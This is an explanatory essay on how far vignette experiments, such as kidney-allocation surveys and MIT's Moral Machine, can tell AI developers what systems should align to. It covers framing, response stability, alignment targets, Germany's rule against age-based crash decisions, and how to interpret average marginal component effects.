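# How much vignette experiments can tell us about what AI should align to

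## What a vignette experiment is and why AI developers might use one

A vignette experiment is a study in which people read a short description of an invented situation, the *vignette*, and then judge it or decide what should happen. Researchers write the description, so they can alter a detail and see whether people's answers change. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) traces the method in sociology to Peter Rossi, more than fifty years earlier. Psychologists and management scholars use it too. Some AI systems make or advise on moral decisions, such as who gets a scarce organ. AI researchers are interested in vignette experiments because people's answers seem like an affordable way to find out how such a system ought to decide.

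In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers showed everyone the same two pairs of patients, taken from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024). In the second pair, there is one kidney for two patients. Judging by the participants' remarks, this appears to be the pair in the earlier survey in which Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one dependent and has waited 5 years, while Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3. The patients also differ in weight and expected working hours.

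Twelve of the twenty participants gave the kidney to Patient A. P13 thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. P14 chose A partly for the sake of the dependent, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." P5 found the choice very hard and gave the kidney to Patient B, saying, "I went with the amount of years that they would last."

Suppose a developer is building a system that ranks transplant patients and wants P5's answer to influence the rankings. A lot has to be true for that to be justified.

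The system needs an *alignment target*, meaning the thing it should conform to, and answers like P5's have to be relevant to that target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished several candidates, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. If the target is the hospital's written policy, P5's choice is not direct evidence of what the system should do, but it is if the target is whatever the public would choose. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the knowledge problem of finding out what people in fact want. A survey can help with the knowledge problem but cannot settle the normative one, however many people take part. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a middle position, treating preferences as data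 from which a machine can learn the standards that suit its role, rather than as the target itself. On that view, P5's "B" is one piece of evidence about good allocation, to be weighed with others.

P5's choice of Patient B did not lead to any real surgery, so it is also a *stated preference*, one that a person reports in answer to a question rather than shows through a choice with real consequences.

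The answer also has to be a response to the patients rather than to how the survey presents them. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or response options when the facts of the case stay the same. It would be a framing effect if P5 had switched to A only because the screen listed dependents above years of life.

It should also be P5's answer on more than one day. *Response stability* is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same scenario on different occasions. Boerstler and colleagues showed people the same pairs of patients repeatedly over two weeks, then calculated the share of showings in which each person picked the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks B in eight showings out of ten scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would average about 0.62, so a score near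 that means very little. For the pair that seems to be P5's, the average was 0.86, which means that roughly one answer in seven went against the participant's usual choice.

*Replication* means repeating a study with new participants to see whether the result recurs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar kidney survey and analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, compared with 10–18% for the controversial cases in the earlier study. The instability recurred, though this is a loose replication because the newer survey used more patient features and fewer sessions.

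*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the study, for other people, situations and stakes. Someone who prefers B in an online interview might not choose B in a real committee meeting, or when the decision is about livers instead of kidneys.

And after all that, a model built on the answers has to act on them, which nobody can read off a survey.

### Why researchers invent the cases

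The main reason to use a vignette is that researchers can change one fact and keep the others the same. In real hospitals, the patients who have waited longest may also be older or sicker, so an observer cannot easily tell which fact influenced the doctors. In an invented case, the researcher can lengthen only the wait. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) adds the ethical reason that some events are too harmful to stage. Its example is an office romance that ends in an accusation of sexual harassment, which researchers can describe to participants but could never arrange. Researchers also may not allocate kidneys at random to see who objects.

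Written cases are also cheap to produce, requiring little beyond the researcher's time, whereas one team that wanted video versions had to hire five professional actors. Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant in their kidney survey for up to 600 allocations in two weeks, more than a researcher could get from any transplant committee in that time.

Rare situations are a particular problem for machines. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that crashes make up a small part of the data a driving system might receive, so the system has few examples to learn from. Invented cases can supply more examples, including situations that have never happened. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette study of parents' choices, argues for the method partly because it can collect judgments about circumstances that do not yet exist in the population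 under study. Developers face much the same problem when they want to know how people would like a future system to behave.

Researchers who use vignettes give up realism. Aguinis and Bradley concede that people are unlikely to respond to a description of a corporate merger as they would to a real one, and they report the standing criticism that vignette studies show what can happen but not that it does. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, describe three ways a case can lack realism: participants may not take it seriously, its events may not resemble anything in their lives, and it may not trigger the mental processes that a real case would. They are mainly concerned about the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. When they surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little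 at the version in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge, and 33% at the version with a switch. P14's remark about sleep suggests that people take the kidney pair more seriously, at least in a live interview.

The lost realism seems to matter more in some studies than in others. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared survey answers about immigrants with a real-world benchmark, and the estimates from their best design came within 2 percentage points of it on average. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) asked Hungarians how willing they would be to donate their social media data, then sent the same people a real request nine months later. Stated willingness had a modest correlation of 0.28 with actual donation.

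### Three designs

The simplest design is a single story with a rating. In *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, participants read one-line stories, such as one about a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin to make it perform, and rated each from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). Such ratings are easy to collect, but an average of 4 shows only that people disapprove, not which detail they disapprove of or what they would give up to prevent it. People who see only one story also have nothing to compare it with, and Aguinis and Bradley warn that their answers may therefore not reflect what they think.

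Giving two versions of a story to different groups can show whether the detail that changed affects people's answers. Steiner and colleagues wanted to know whether Austrians think a man and a woman should earn the same for the same job. Most people would probably give the socially acceptable answer if asked directly, so some respondents saw only descriptions of men, such as Mr. Lang, a 29-year-old architect with five years' experience who had taken three months of parental leave, and others saw only descriptions of women. Everyone named a fair income, and no respondent could tell that the study was about gender. The difference between the two groups' answers is an estimate of gender's effect at the group level, since no respondent compared a man with a woman. Researchers can use the same design to detect a framing effect by keeping the facts the same, changing only the wording, and giving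 each version to a different group.

The remaining design varies many features at once. Steiner and colleagues also varied education, experience, industry and parental leave, which together with gender made 162 possible employees. That is too many for one person to judge, so each respondent judged nine. In the Hungarian survey, Kmetty and Stefkovics split 192 versions of a data request into 16 packs of 12. When participants choose between options whose features vary at random, researchers usually call the method *conjoint analysis*. It estimates how much each feature affects the choice. The best-known AI study with a similar design is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should spare.

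With enough choices of this kind a researcher can fit a weight to each feature. Keswani and colleagues used a standard formula for the kidney pairs, in which P(A) is the probability that a person chooses Patient A:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Compared with patient B, patient A would gain 10 fewer years of life, has one more dependent and has waited 2 years longer, so the sum is −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. That gives A a 43% chance of being chosen, so the rule predicts B. If the weight on dependents were 0.9 instead, the sum would be +0.1 and the rule would predict A.

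The design requires the researcher to pick the features beforehand and use a formula that suits the way people decide. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues raise doubts about both for kidney allocation. Four of the twenty people interviewed wanted more information before they could judge firmly. Ten used cut-offs or other adjustments that a plain weighted sum misses. P18, for instance, saw little difference between having one dependent and having two, because the suffering would be enormous either way.

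### How answers reach an AI system

The answers have four main uses. Developers can use them as training labels, training a model to reproduce the answer people gave to each scenario. They can also fit a decision rule, like the weights above, and apply it to patients no participant saw. People who draft written principles for a model can draw on the answers, alongside looser public comments such as "The AI should be fun", one of the samples in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Evaluators can keep the scenarios out of training and use them as a test.

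Testing looks like the safest of these because it doesn't change the model, but it has its own problems. LaCroix objects that such a test measures how closely a system agrees with average human opinion, and so uses survey data in place of moral facts. The scores can also be unreliable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five language models pairs of short stories of wrongdoing that people had already rated for severity, and asked which act was worse. They then swapped the order within each pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the swap changed either the model's ranking of moral principles or the way it failed to produce a consistent one. When the results were averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models still appeared to hold a stable ranking much like that of most people, so a developer who saw only the averages would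 have missed the effect of order.

Someone deciding whether P5's answer, and thousands like it, should shape a model can order the checks to catch fatal problems early. The first question is what the answers are supposed to prove, since even a perfect survey of the wrong thing is useless. The next questions are what the reported numbers measure and whether the answers hold up under other wordings, with other response options and on other days. After that, the answers can be checked with new participants and new scenarios, and then against choices with real stakes. The same checks can be applied to experiments on how people revise their beliefs, which don't ask about right and wrong. How the answers would enter a model, and whether the finished model acts on them, are worth asking only after these checks.

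## First step: state what the answers are supposed to prove

Players of the Moral Machine, the online game about driverless cars, tended to spare the young rather than the old. Someone who reads that result could take it to support any of four claims:

1. People gave this answer to these scenarios.
2. They hold the view stably, and would express it again in other words and on other days.
3. They would accept a system that acts on it.
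4. The system ought to act on it.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom within a paragraph. Each move needs its own premise, though.

Even reporting an answer takes some care, because the researcher has to know what people thought the question was. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, mention that one of them asked relatives to play the game. The relatives chose differently depending on whether they took a figure with a medical symbol to be a doctor or a patient. The data would show this as a disagreement about whom to save, when they actually disagreed about what the picture meant.

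Researchers can test whether an answer reflects a stable view by checking whether it changes with the framing, whether the same person gives it again when asked later, and whether the result replicates. The players must also resemble the public for that view to count as the public's.

People's stable views show what they will accept only if they will tolerate from a real machine what they judge right in a story, which is often doubtful. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes an earlier study by the Moral Machine team in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. The same participants would rather buy a car that protects its passengers, and they said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. People can also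 accept a rule they disagree with, as they do with many laws.

The last step needs a premise such as "a system ought to do what the people it affects would accept." That may well be true, but no survey can establish it. If nine hundred out of a thousand people say that machines should follow public opinion, that is one more fact about public opinion, and anyone who treats it as binding has already assumed the premise. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* traces the problem to the distinction between facts and values, arguing that what people do or believe cannot settle what anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Training a machine on examples of good conduct, with no written principles, does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide whose conduct counts and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists.

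Some people treat a widely shared judgment as evidence of what is right, rather than as a mandate based on people's acceptance. The two arguments call for different surveys, because a mandate has to come from the people the system will affect, while evidence should come from people who judge carefully, whoever they are. According to MINT's summary of their paper, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution. They concluded that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial output is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

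### Which targets a vignette could measure

Gabriel's list has six possible alignment targets, and vignettes suit some of them much better than others.

| Target | The system does what... | What a vignette can show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Very little, since a participant judging a story is not giving the system orders |
| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | How people understand an instruction or rule, including in cases its writer forgot |
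| Revealed preferences | my behavior shows I prefer | Nothing directly, since nobody makes a real choice |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | An approximation, if participants get the facts and time to think |
| Interests | is best for me, objectively speaking | What people believe is good for someone, which may be wrong |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Beliefs about right and wrong in particular cases |

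Vignettes are probably least controversial as evidence of what people intend. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only." An ordinary sedan carrying medical staff may be allowed in, while an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit may not. A vignette study could help a developer of driverless cars learn how people interpret that sign, without anyone having to claim that the answers reveal moral truth.

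Revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people actually face. Gabriel points out that this makes emergencies hard to model, even though they may matter a great deal morally. Vignettes fill this gap with stated preferences, but they do so where there is the least real behavior to check those preferences against.

Answers to vignettes are poor evidence of people's interests. Savulescu and colleagues describe research in which members of the public always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people in an emergency, even when the disability was mild. They also cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and that disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. A hospital that wanted to serve its patients' interests would learn more from disabled patients than from the public's answers.

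Values are the closest match because, according to Gabriel, a system can in practice only be aligned with beliefs about value, not with value itself. But he wants principles that people endorse on reflection, and a choice between two pictures is not a principle. Someone who spares the child may be counting the years the child has left, or the years the old man has already had, or may think that adults should protect children. These principles all favor sparing the child here, but they lead to different choices in other cases.

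### Four roles for the answers

A developer who has settled on a target still has to decide what the answers are for. The most ambitious use is to treat them as the target itself. Some members of the Moral Machine team helped build a system that does this. It learns from the choices of 1.3 million people and decides each dilemma by a sort of vote.

Even perfect data would not determine what such a system should do in every case. Suppose three members of a transplant committee rank three patients. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever patient is chosen, a majority would rather save another. Gabriel cites results of this type, beginning with Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, which show that any consistent rule for combining individual rankings will violate some mild condition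 of reasonableness, so whoever picks the rule makes a moral choice that the voters did not make.

The answers could instead limit the acceptable targets by ruling out whatever the public would find intolerable, leaving somebody else to choose among the remaining options. Similarly, the political philosopher David Miller holds that a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs. A veto gives the public less power than choosing the target would, but a public that could not tolerate equal treatment for a minority would still veto the right policy.

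A third use is to forecast public reaction, which doesn't require assuming that public opinion has any moral authority. A manufacturer convinced that the public is wrong about age still has reason to find out how angry people will be.

The answers can also be one input to reflection, to be weighed against principles, law and expert advice. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, mostly describe their results in these last two ways. They called the strongest preferences "building blocks" for discussion, even if policymakers do not endorse them. They also wrote that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of cultural differences. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), their reason is that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they strayed too far from what the public thinks.

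Furey and Hill are not persuaded that the project was only meant to start a conversation, because the voting system's designers wrote that it could "arguably" make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas. LaCroix also notices that the purpose shifted, since Awad described the original one as purely descriptive, yet he and two others from the team put their names to the voting system. This criticism of the voting system is fair, but it doesn't apply to a transport ministry that uses the same data to predict complaints.

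### Objections to taking morality from polls

The philosopher John Harris thinks the exercise is useless. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer. He says public morality developed over a long time through history, literature and personal experience, while an online game collects only thoughtless reactions. He also accuses the team of ignoring the law. In 1884, an English court rejected necessity as a defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy. Harris therefore sees no reason why a carmaker should be free to decide in advance whom to kill.

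Paulo and colleagues answer each of his points. Laws change, and in a democracy they often change because a majority wants them to, so a conflict with current law does not show that a preference is immoral. The sailors also had to decide in an emergency, whereas a legislature can write rules for driverless cars long before a crash. As for expertise, the evidence suggests that the order and framing of cases sway professional philosophers too. Paulo and colleagues do accept that some majorities should not count, such as a majority for sparing the elderly in a population that is 70% elderly.

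There is a good case that the data have some use. But this doesn't show that they have any authority, because the unreliability of philosophers doesn't make the public more reliable.

Human rights law supports a narrower objection that doesn't depend on any theory of moral truth. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in securing it. A car programmed always to hit the older person would remove any chance an older person had of being spared, even if a majority approved. English-speaking courts take a similar approach to the "reasonable person" standard they use to judge negligence. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court explained that testimony from ordinary people can't establish what a reasonable person would do, because the court applies the standard itself.

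Paulo and colleagues also see a human rights argument on the other side. States have a duty to protect people from avoidable dangers, which might oblige them to save one group when the alternative is to let both die. This seems right, but it shows only that a state may have to choose between the groups, not that it may choose by age.

Furey and Hill also object that the game shows people too narrow a range of cases. Most people think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others. Most also think a parent may refuse to kill their own four children to save five strangers. And if a car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one passenger is wearing a seatbelt, it seems wrong to aim at the careful passenger merely because that person is more likely to survive. Furey and Hill conclude that the public does not believe in saving the most lives at any cost, and that the Moral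 Machine makes it look as if they do by leaving such cases out. They compare the project to a physicist who defends general relativity using only the observations that favor it.

The warning about scope is sound, because a preference found in one set of cases may not hold in another. But the game is less one-sided than they claim. It varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and players favored those who were, which is close to the point of the seatbelt example.

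LaCroix argues that a developer who scores a machine on its answers to moral dilemmas is making a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers use dilemmas to study moral distinctions and intuitions. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion, to study a moral distinction without the strong feelings that abortion arouses. Philosophers change one feature of a case at a time until their intuitions shift, then try to explain the shift. Their conclusions take the form "if you have these intuitions, this is what explains them."

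One reply is that there may be no moral facts for a machine to get right, in which case agreement with the public is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point. He worries that researchers measure agreement, label it "ethics," and eventually forget the difference. This concedes quite a lot, because a developer who claims only that "this model agrees with 80% of respondents" has largely met his objection. The objection is also less persuasive for vignettes that aren't dilemmas, such as a choice between killing one stranger and killing five when nothing else differs.

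### Testing the answers against principles

Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version of *reflective equilibrium* as an alternative to both following the public and ignoring it. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's method of adjusting one's judgments about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public.

Researchers should first discard answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions or on a passing mood. They should also check that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Next, a group of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and citizens compares the remaining judgments with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a public preference, the stronger the case for acting on it. If it conflicts with all or most reasonable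 theories, the group should drop it, however popular it is. Unlike in Rawls's method, the group does not try to revise the theories, because it only needs to produce a policy.

Saving the greater number passes easily. Utilitarians favor it because it does the most good. Contractualists, who ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, favor it because someone who didn't know which of the six people they would be would have a five in six chance of surviving if the five were saved. The public agrees. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) reports a survey in which only 2 of 109 people would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. The preference for sparing women over men fails because neither theory gives sex any weight in itself.

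This is the most useful of the proposals for a developer, who can use it to decide what to do with a survey result. But the outcome depends on which theories are included, and there is no rule for cases where they disagree. Savulescu writes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition. The screening can also be too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data probably robust, partly because the sample was enormous and players who saw only pictures answered like those who read descriptions. Neither fact shows what players would have done if they had been given an option to treat everyone alike.

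Other contractualists would put agreement, and not opinion, at the center. Levine and colleagues propose that a system should approximate the deal that everyone affected would make if they could negotiate properly. One way they measure the quality of a deal is to multiply together the amounts by which each person gains compared with having no deal:

mutual benefit = (gain to person 1) × (gain to person 2) × ... × (gain to person N)

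Choosing the arrangement with the largest product of gains can give a very different result from a poll. Suppose one arrangement gives three people gains of 10, 10 and 0, and another gives each of them 4. Two of the three would vote for the first, but its product is 0, while the product for the second is 64.

Surveys can still help estimate how much people stand to gain or lose, and collect views on existing rules. Citizens' assemblies come closer to real bargaining. When there is no time for either, the system can simulate a negotiation or fall back on a rule. Levine and colleagues tested AI models on cases in which breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, and simulated bargaining scored almost perfectly. But they had written the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that models can apply the method without showing that the people in the stories would agree.

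In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version centered on impartial deliberation. That could matter a good deal, because a bargain between self-interested parties tends to favor whoever can most easily walk away. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, argues that AI should align to the principles that fair processes produce, according to an abstract from the University of Oxford, because the people a system affects are owed a justification for what it does. On any of these views, a vignette answer helps to work out what people could agree to, but it is not an agreement.

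### A German rule and a public preference

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a panel to write rules for driverless cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published its report the following June, and that August the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, explicitly including age. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

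The Moral Machine results seem to conflict with Germany's rule, since sparing the young was one of participants' three strongest preferences. Does that give Germany a reason to change the rule?

Players did choose to spare the young, but whether they hold that view stably is less certain. The game was a *forced choice*, meaning that players could not decline or treat the parties alike. When other researchers added an equal-treatment option, most people chose it over sparing the young. The preference for the young was also much weaker in the group of mainly Asian countries than elsewhere.

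Even if Germans firmly believe the child should live, they might still reject a car that acts on this belief. A person could spare the child in every story and, without inconsistency, support a law that forbids manufacturers to build cars that estimate pedestrians' ages and rank them. To find out whether people would accept such cars, a researcher would have to ask about the car and the law as well as the crash.

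Whether the car *ought* to spare the young remains a moral question on which theories disagree. Utilitarians would usually save a 20-year-old before a 60-year-old because the younger person has more life ahead. Savulescu argues that contractualists would too, since anyone who didn't know which of the two they would be should prefer the rescue that adds about 60 years of life over the one that adds about 20. Rule 9 reflects the Kantian view that human dignity forbids such trade-offs. Harris would treat everyone equally until they have had a "fair innings," which he once put at about 70 years, so on his view the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old have the same claim to be saved.

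In Savulescu's own surveys, people preferred to save the younger patient even when both would live equally long afterward, such as a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years. Utilitarianism does not support that preference. Savulescu suggests that the younger person deserves more because they have had less of a good life, but that is a different principle and would need its own defense.

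So collective reflective equilibrium doesn't overturn Rule 9. Some serious theories support the popular preference and others reject it, and the method has no procedure for settling such cases. The preference can't serve as the target in Germany while the rule stands, and it is weak evidence that the public would find equal treatment intolerable. Knowing about it could still help the ministry prepare for the reaction when a car that ignores age kills a child. The preference is also a reason to ask the public. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, didn't object to Germany consulting specialists, but he thought it "unfortunate" that citizens had no chance to give their views, especially as the specialists disagreed.

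## What the Moral Machine measured and how to read its numbers

The strength of a preference for the young partly determines how much it should worry a transport ministry. The Moral Machine team put that strength at 0.49, which readers can easily misread as meaning that 49% of people would spare the young. Knowing what the players saw helps explain what the number means.

### The game

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website that they opened in June 2016 and later translated from English into nine other languages. Each screen shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed, with pictures of two possible outcomes. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The player must answer the question "What should the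 self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Anyone unsure who the figures are can open a written description.

A session consists of 13 accidents. One is completely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among six contrasts: humans and pets, more and fewer characters, young and old, women and men, fit and large people, and people of higher and lower status. In every accident, the software also varies who dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million possible accidents, not counting the random ones.

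The label "young" only means younger than the matched character on the other side. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the software matches children with adults, adults with the elderly, or children with the elderly, and can mix these matches within one accident. If a girl and a man face a woman and an old man, the man counts as young. The published preference for "the young" is therefore partly a preference for adults over the elderly. "Higher status" is also narrower than it sounds, because the published estimate compares executives with homeless people and leaves out any status scenario that includes a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal.

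### What the players chose

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Players strongly preferred to spare humans, larger groups and the young, and had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives. They had a slight preference, 0.06, for letting the car stay on course.

After a session, 492,921 players answered optional questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both favored female characters, though women did so more strongly. The published text gives the difference as 0.06%, but the authors probably meant 6 percentage points, which is what 0.06 means on the scale used for the paper's other estimates.

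The team calculated nine preference scores for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players, then grouped countries with similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Players in the Southern cluster favored the young, women and the fit more strongly than players elsewhere, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster.

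These comparisons use standardized scores, which show where a country stands relative to others, so a country near the bottom for sparing the young may still favor them. The number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If each of the 101 played one session, together they judged about 200 age scenarios, which gives their country's age estimate a margin of error of roughly ±0.12, regardless of the millions of answers from other countries.

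Awad and colleagues also checked whether culturally similar countries gave similar answers. For 72 countries, they compared the distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The correlation was 0.49. Players in countries with more economic inequality also more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. The researchers offer such correlations as support for the game's external validity, despite the self-selected sample.

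This correlation is decent evidence that the game picks up real differences between cultures, since random clicking would not produce it. But it can't show that the measured preferences have the right strength in any country. Suppose players everywhere favor the young by 0.2 more than other people in their country do. Subtracting 0.2 from every country's score would leave the distances between countries unchanged, so the correlation would still be 0.49.

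### What 0.49 means

The number is an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced it for conjoint analysis. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = the sum, over all combinations of the other features, of [P(spared if younger) − P(spared if older)] × the share of scenarios with that combination

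Every age scenario in the Moral Machine sets a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survives. If the younger group survives with probability p, the older group survives with probability 1 − p, so:

AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

p = (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745

When the choice was between younger and older characters, players spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%, a difference of 0.49. Tossing a coin would give a difference of 0, and always sparing the young would give 1. It is wrong to say that players were "49% more likely" to spare the young, because 74.5% is nearly three times 25.5%. The 0.06 for staying on course means that players stayed on course about 53% of the time.

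The size of an AMCE also depends on how a study pairs its options. In most studies of political candidates, the computer draws each candidate separately, so a woman often runs against another woman. Suppose half of the Moral Machine's age scenarios had involved two groups of the same age. Groups in those scenarios would survive half the time on average, so the overall survival rate would fall to 62.25% for the younger groups and rise to 37.75% for the older ones. The AMCE would drop to 0.245 even if no player changed their mind. Awad and colleagues expected this kind of halving for five of their nine effects. Late in the project, they added a small number of same-type scenarios but left them out of the main results. Comparing 0.49 with an AMCE from another study therefore requires checking how that study paired its options.

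Careless or wavering answers also shrink the AMCE. If players would spare the young 90% of the time but click the opposite picture in a fifth of scenarios, the young survive in 74% of them, and a true AMCE of 0.8 is measured as 0.48. King (2024), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reports that such error is large in conjoint surveys and biases the results if researchers ignore it. His evidence covers 9,472 respondents, and he recommends adding one question to a survey to estimate the error. Researchers can't easily estimate it from the Moral Machine data, since a player would almost never see the same accident twice.

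### Why an AMCE is not a majority view

The 74.5% is a share of decisions, not of people. Suppose that 60% of players spare the young 45% of the time. They mostly go by some other rule, such as never making the car swerve, but now and then they make an exception for an old person. The remaining 40% always spare the young. Then the young survive in this share of scenarios:

0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.67

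The AMCE is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34, a clear preference for the young, although most people lean slightly the other way.

With the actual result, there is less room for this. Players who don't lean toward the young spare them at most half the time, and players who do lean that way can spare them at most every time. If m is the share who lean toward the young, and every player counts equally, then:

0.745 ≤ m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0.5

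So m, the share of people who favor the young, could be anything from 49% to 100%. People often misread the result to mean that 49% favor the young, but that is only the lowest share that fits the data. A session contains only two age scenarios, too few to show whether a particular player tends to favor the young or the old.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) raised this problem for elections, where political scientists often treat AMCEs as a guide to what the majority wants. It showed that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of the majority's preference even when everyone answers rationally. Imai's conference slides, *Discussion* (2020), reproduce the paper's example of five voters and four candidates. Three voters care most about party, but within each party they prefer the man. They rank the Republican man first,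 then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two care most about gender and rank the Democratic woman first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man.

| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| Republican man v. Republican woman | 3–2 |
| Republican man v. Democratic woman | 3–2 |
| Republican man v. Democratic man | 3–2 |
| Democratic man v. Republican woman | 0–5 |
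| Democratic man v. Democratic woman | 3–2 |
| Republican woman v. Democratic woman | 3–2 |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, and men win three of the four contests between a man and a woman. But the AMCE of being a man is negative, because men win those three contests 3–2 and lose the fourth 0–5. Across all six contests, men receive 14 of the 30 votes they could have received and women receive 16 of 30, so the AMCE is 14/30 − 16/30, or −1/15.

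Imai also summarizes the reply by Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who interpret the AMCE as an average difference in vote share. On that interpretation, the −1/15 is correct, because women do get more votes in these contests. Defenders of the AMCE can add that a majority preference may be too weak to matter. If nearly everyone prefers the same hair color but uses it only to break ties between otherwise identical candidates, hair color will almost never decide a vote. The AMCE would then be near zero, while counting the people who prefer that color would suggest that hair color matters a great deal.

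Imai thinks both sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about which quantity is more useful, which depends on the application. That seems right, including for cars. A parliament that wants to know whether most citizens favor the young needs a count of people, which the AMCE doesn't give. The AMCE is more useful to a manufacturer that wants to forecast complaints. If its car spared the older group in an accident like those in the game, the players' answers suggest that about three in four decisions would have gone the other way.

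### Which scenarios went into the average

Suppose players spare the young 80% of the time when everyone is crossing legally, but only 50% of the time when the younger group is jaywalking. If both situations appear equally often in a study, the young survive in 65% of scenarios and the AMCE is 0.30. If the young are jaywalking in one scenario out of ten, they survive in 77% of scenarios and the AMCE is 0.54. The players have the same views in both studies, but the mix of scenarios affects the AMCE because jaywalking changes how much weight players give to age. If it didn't, every mix would produce the same AMCE.

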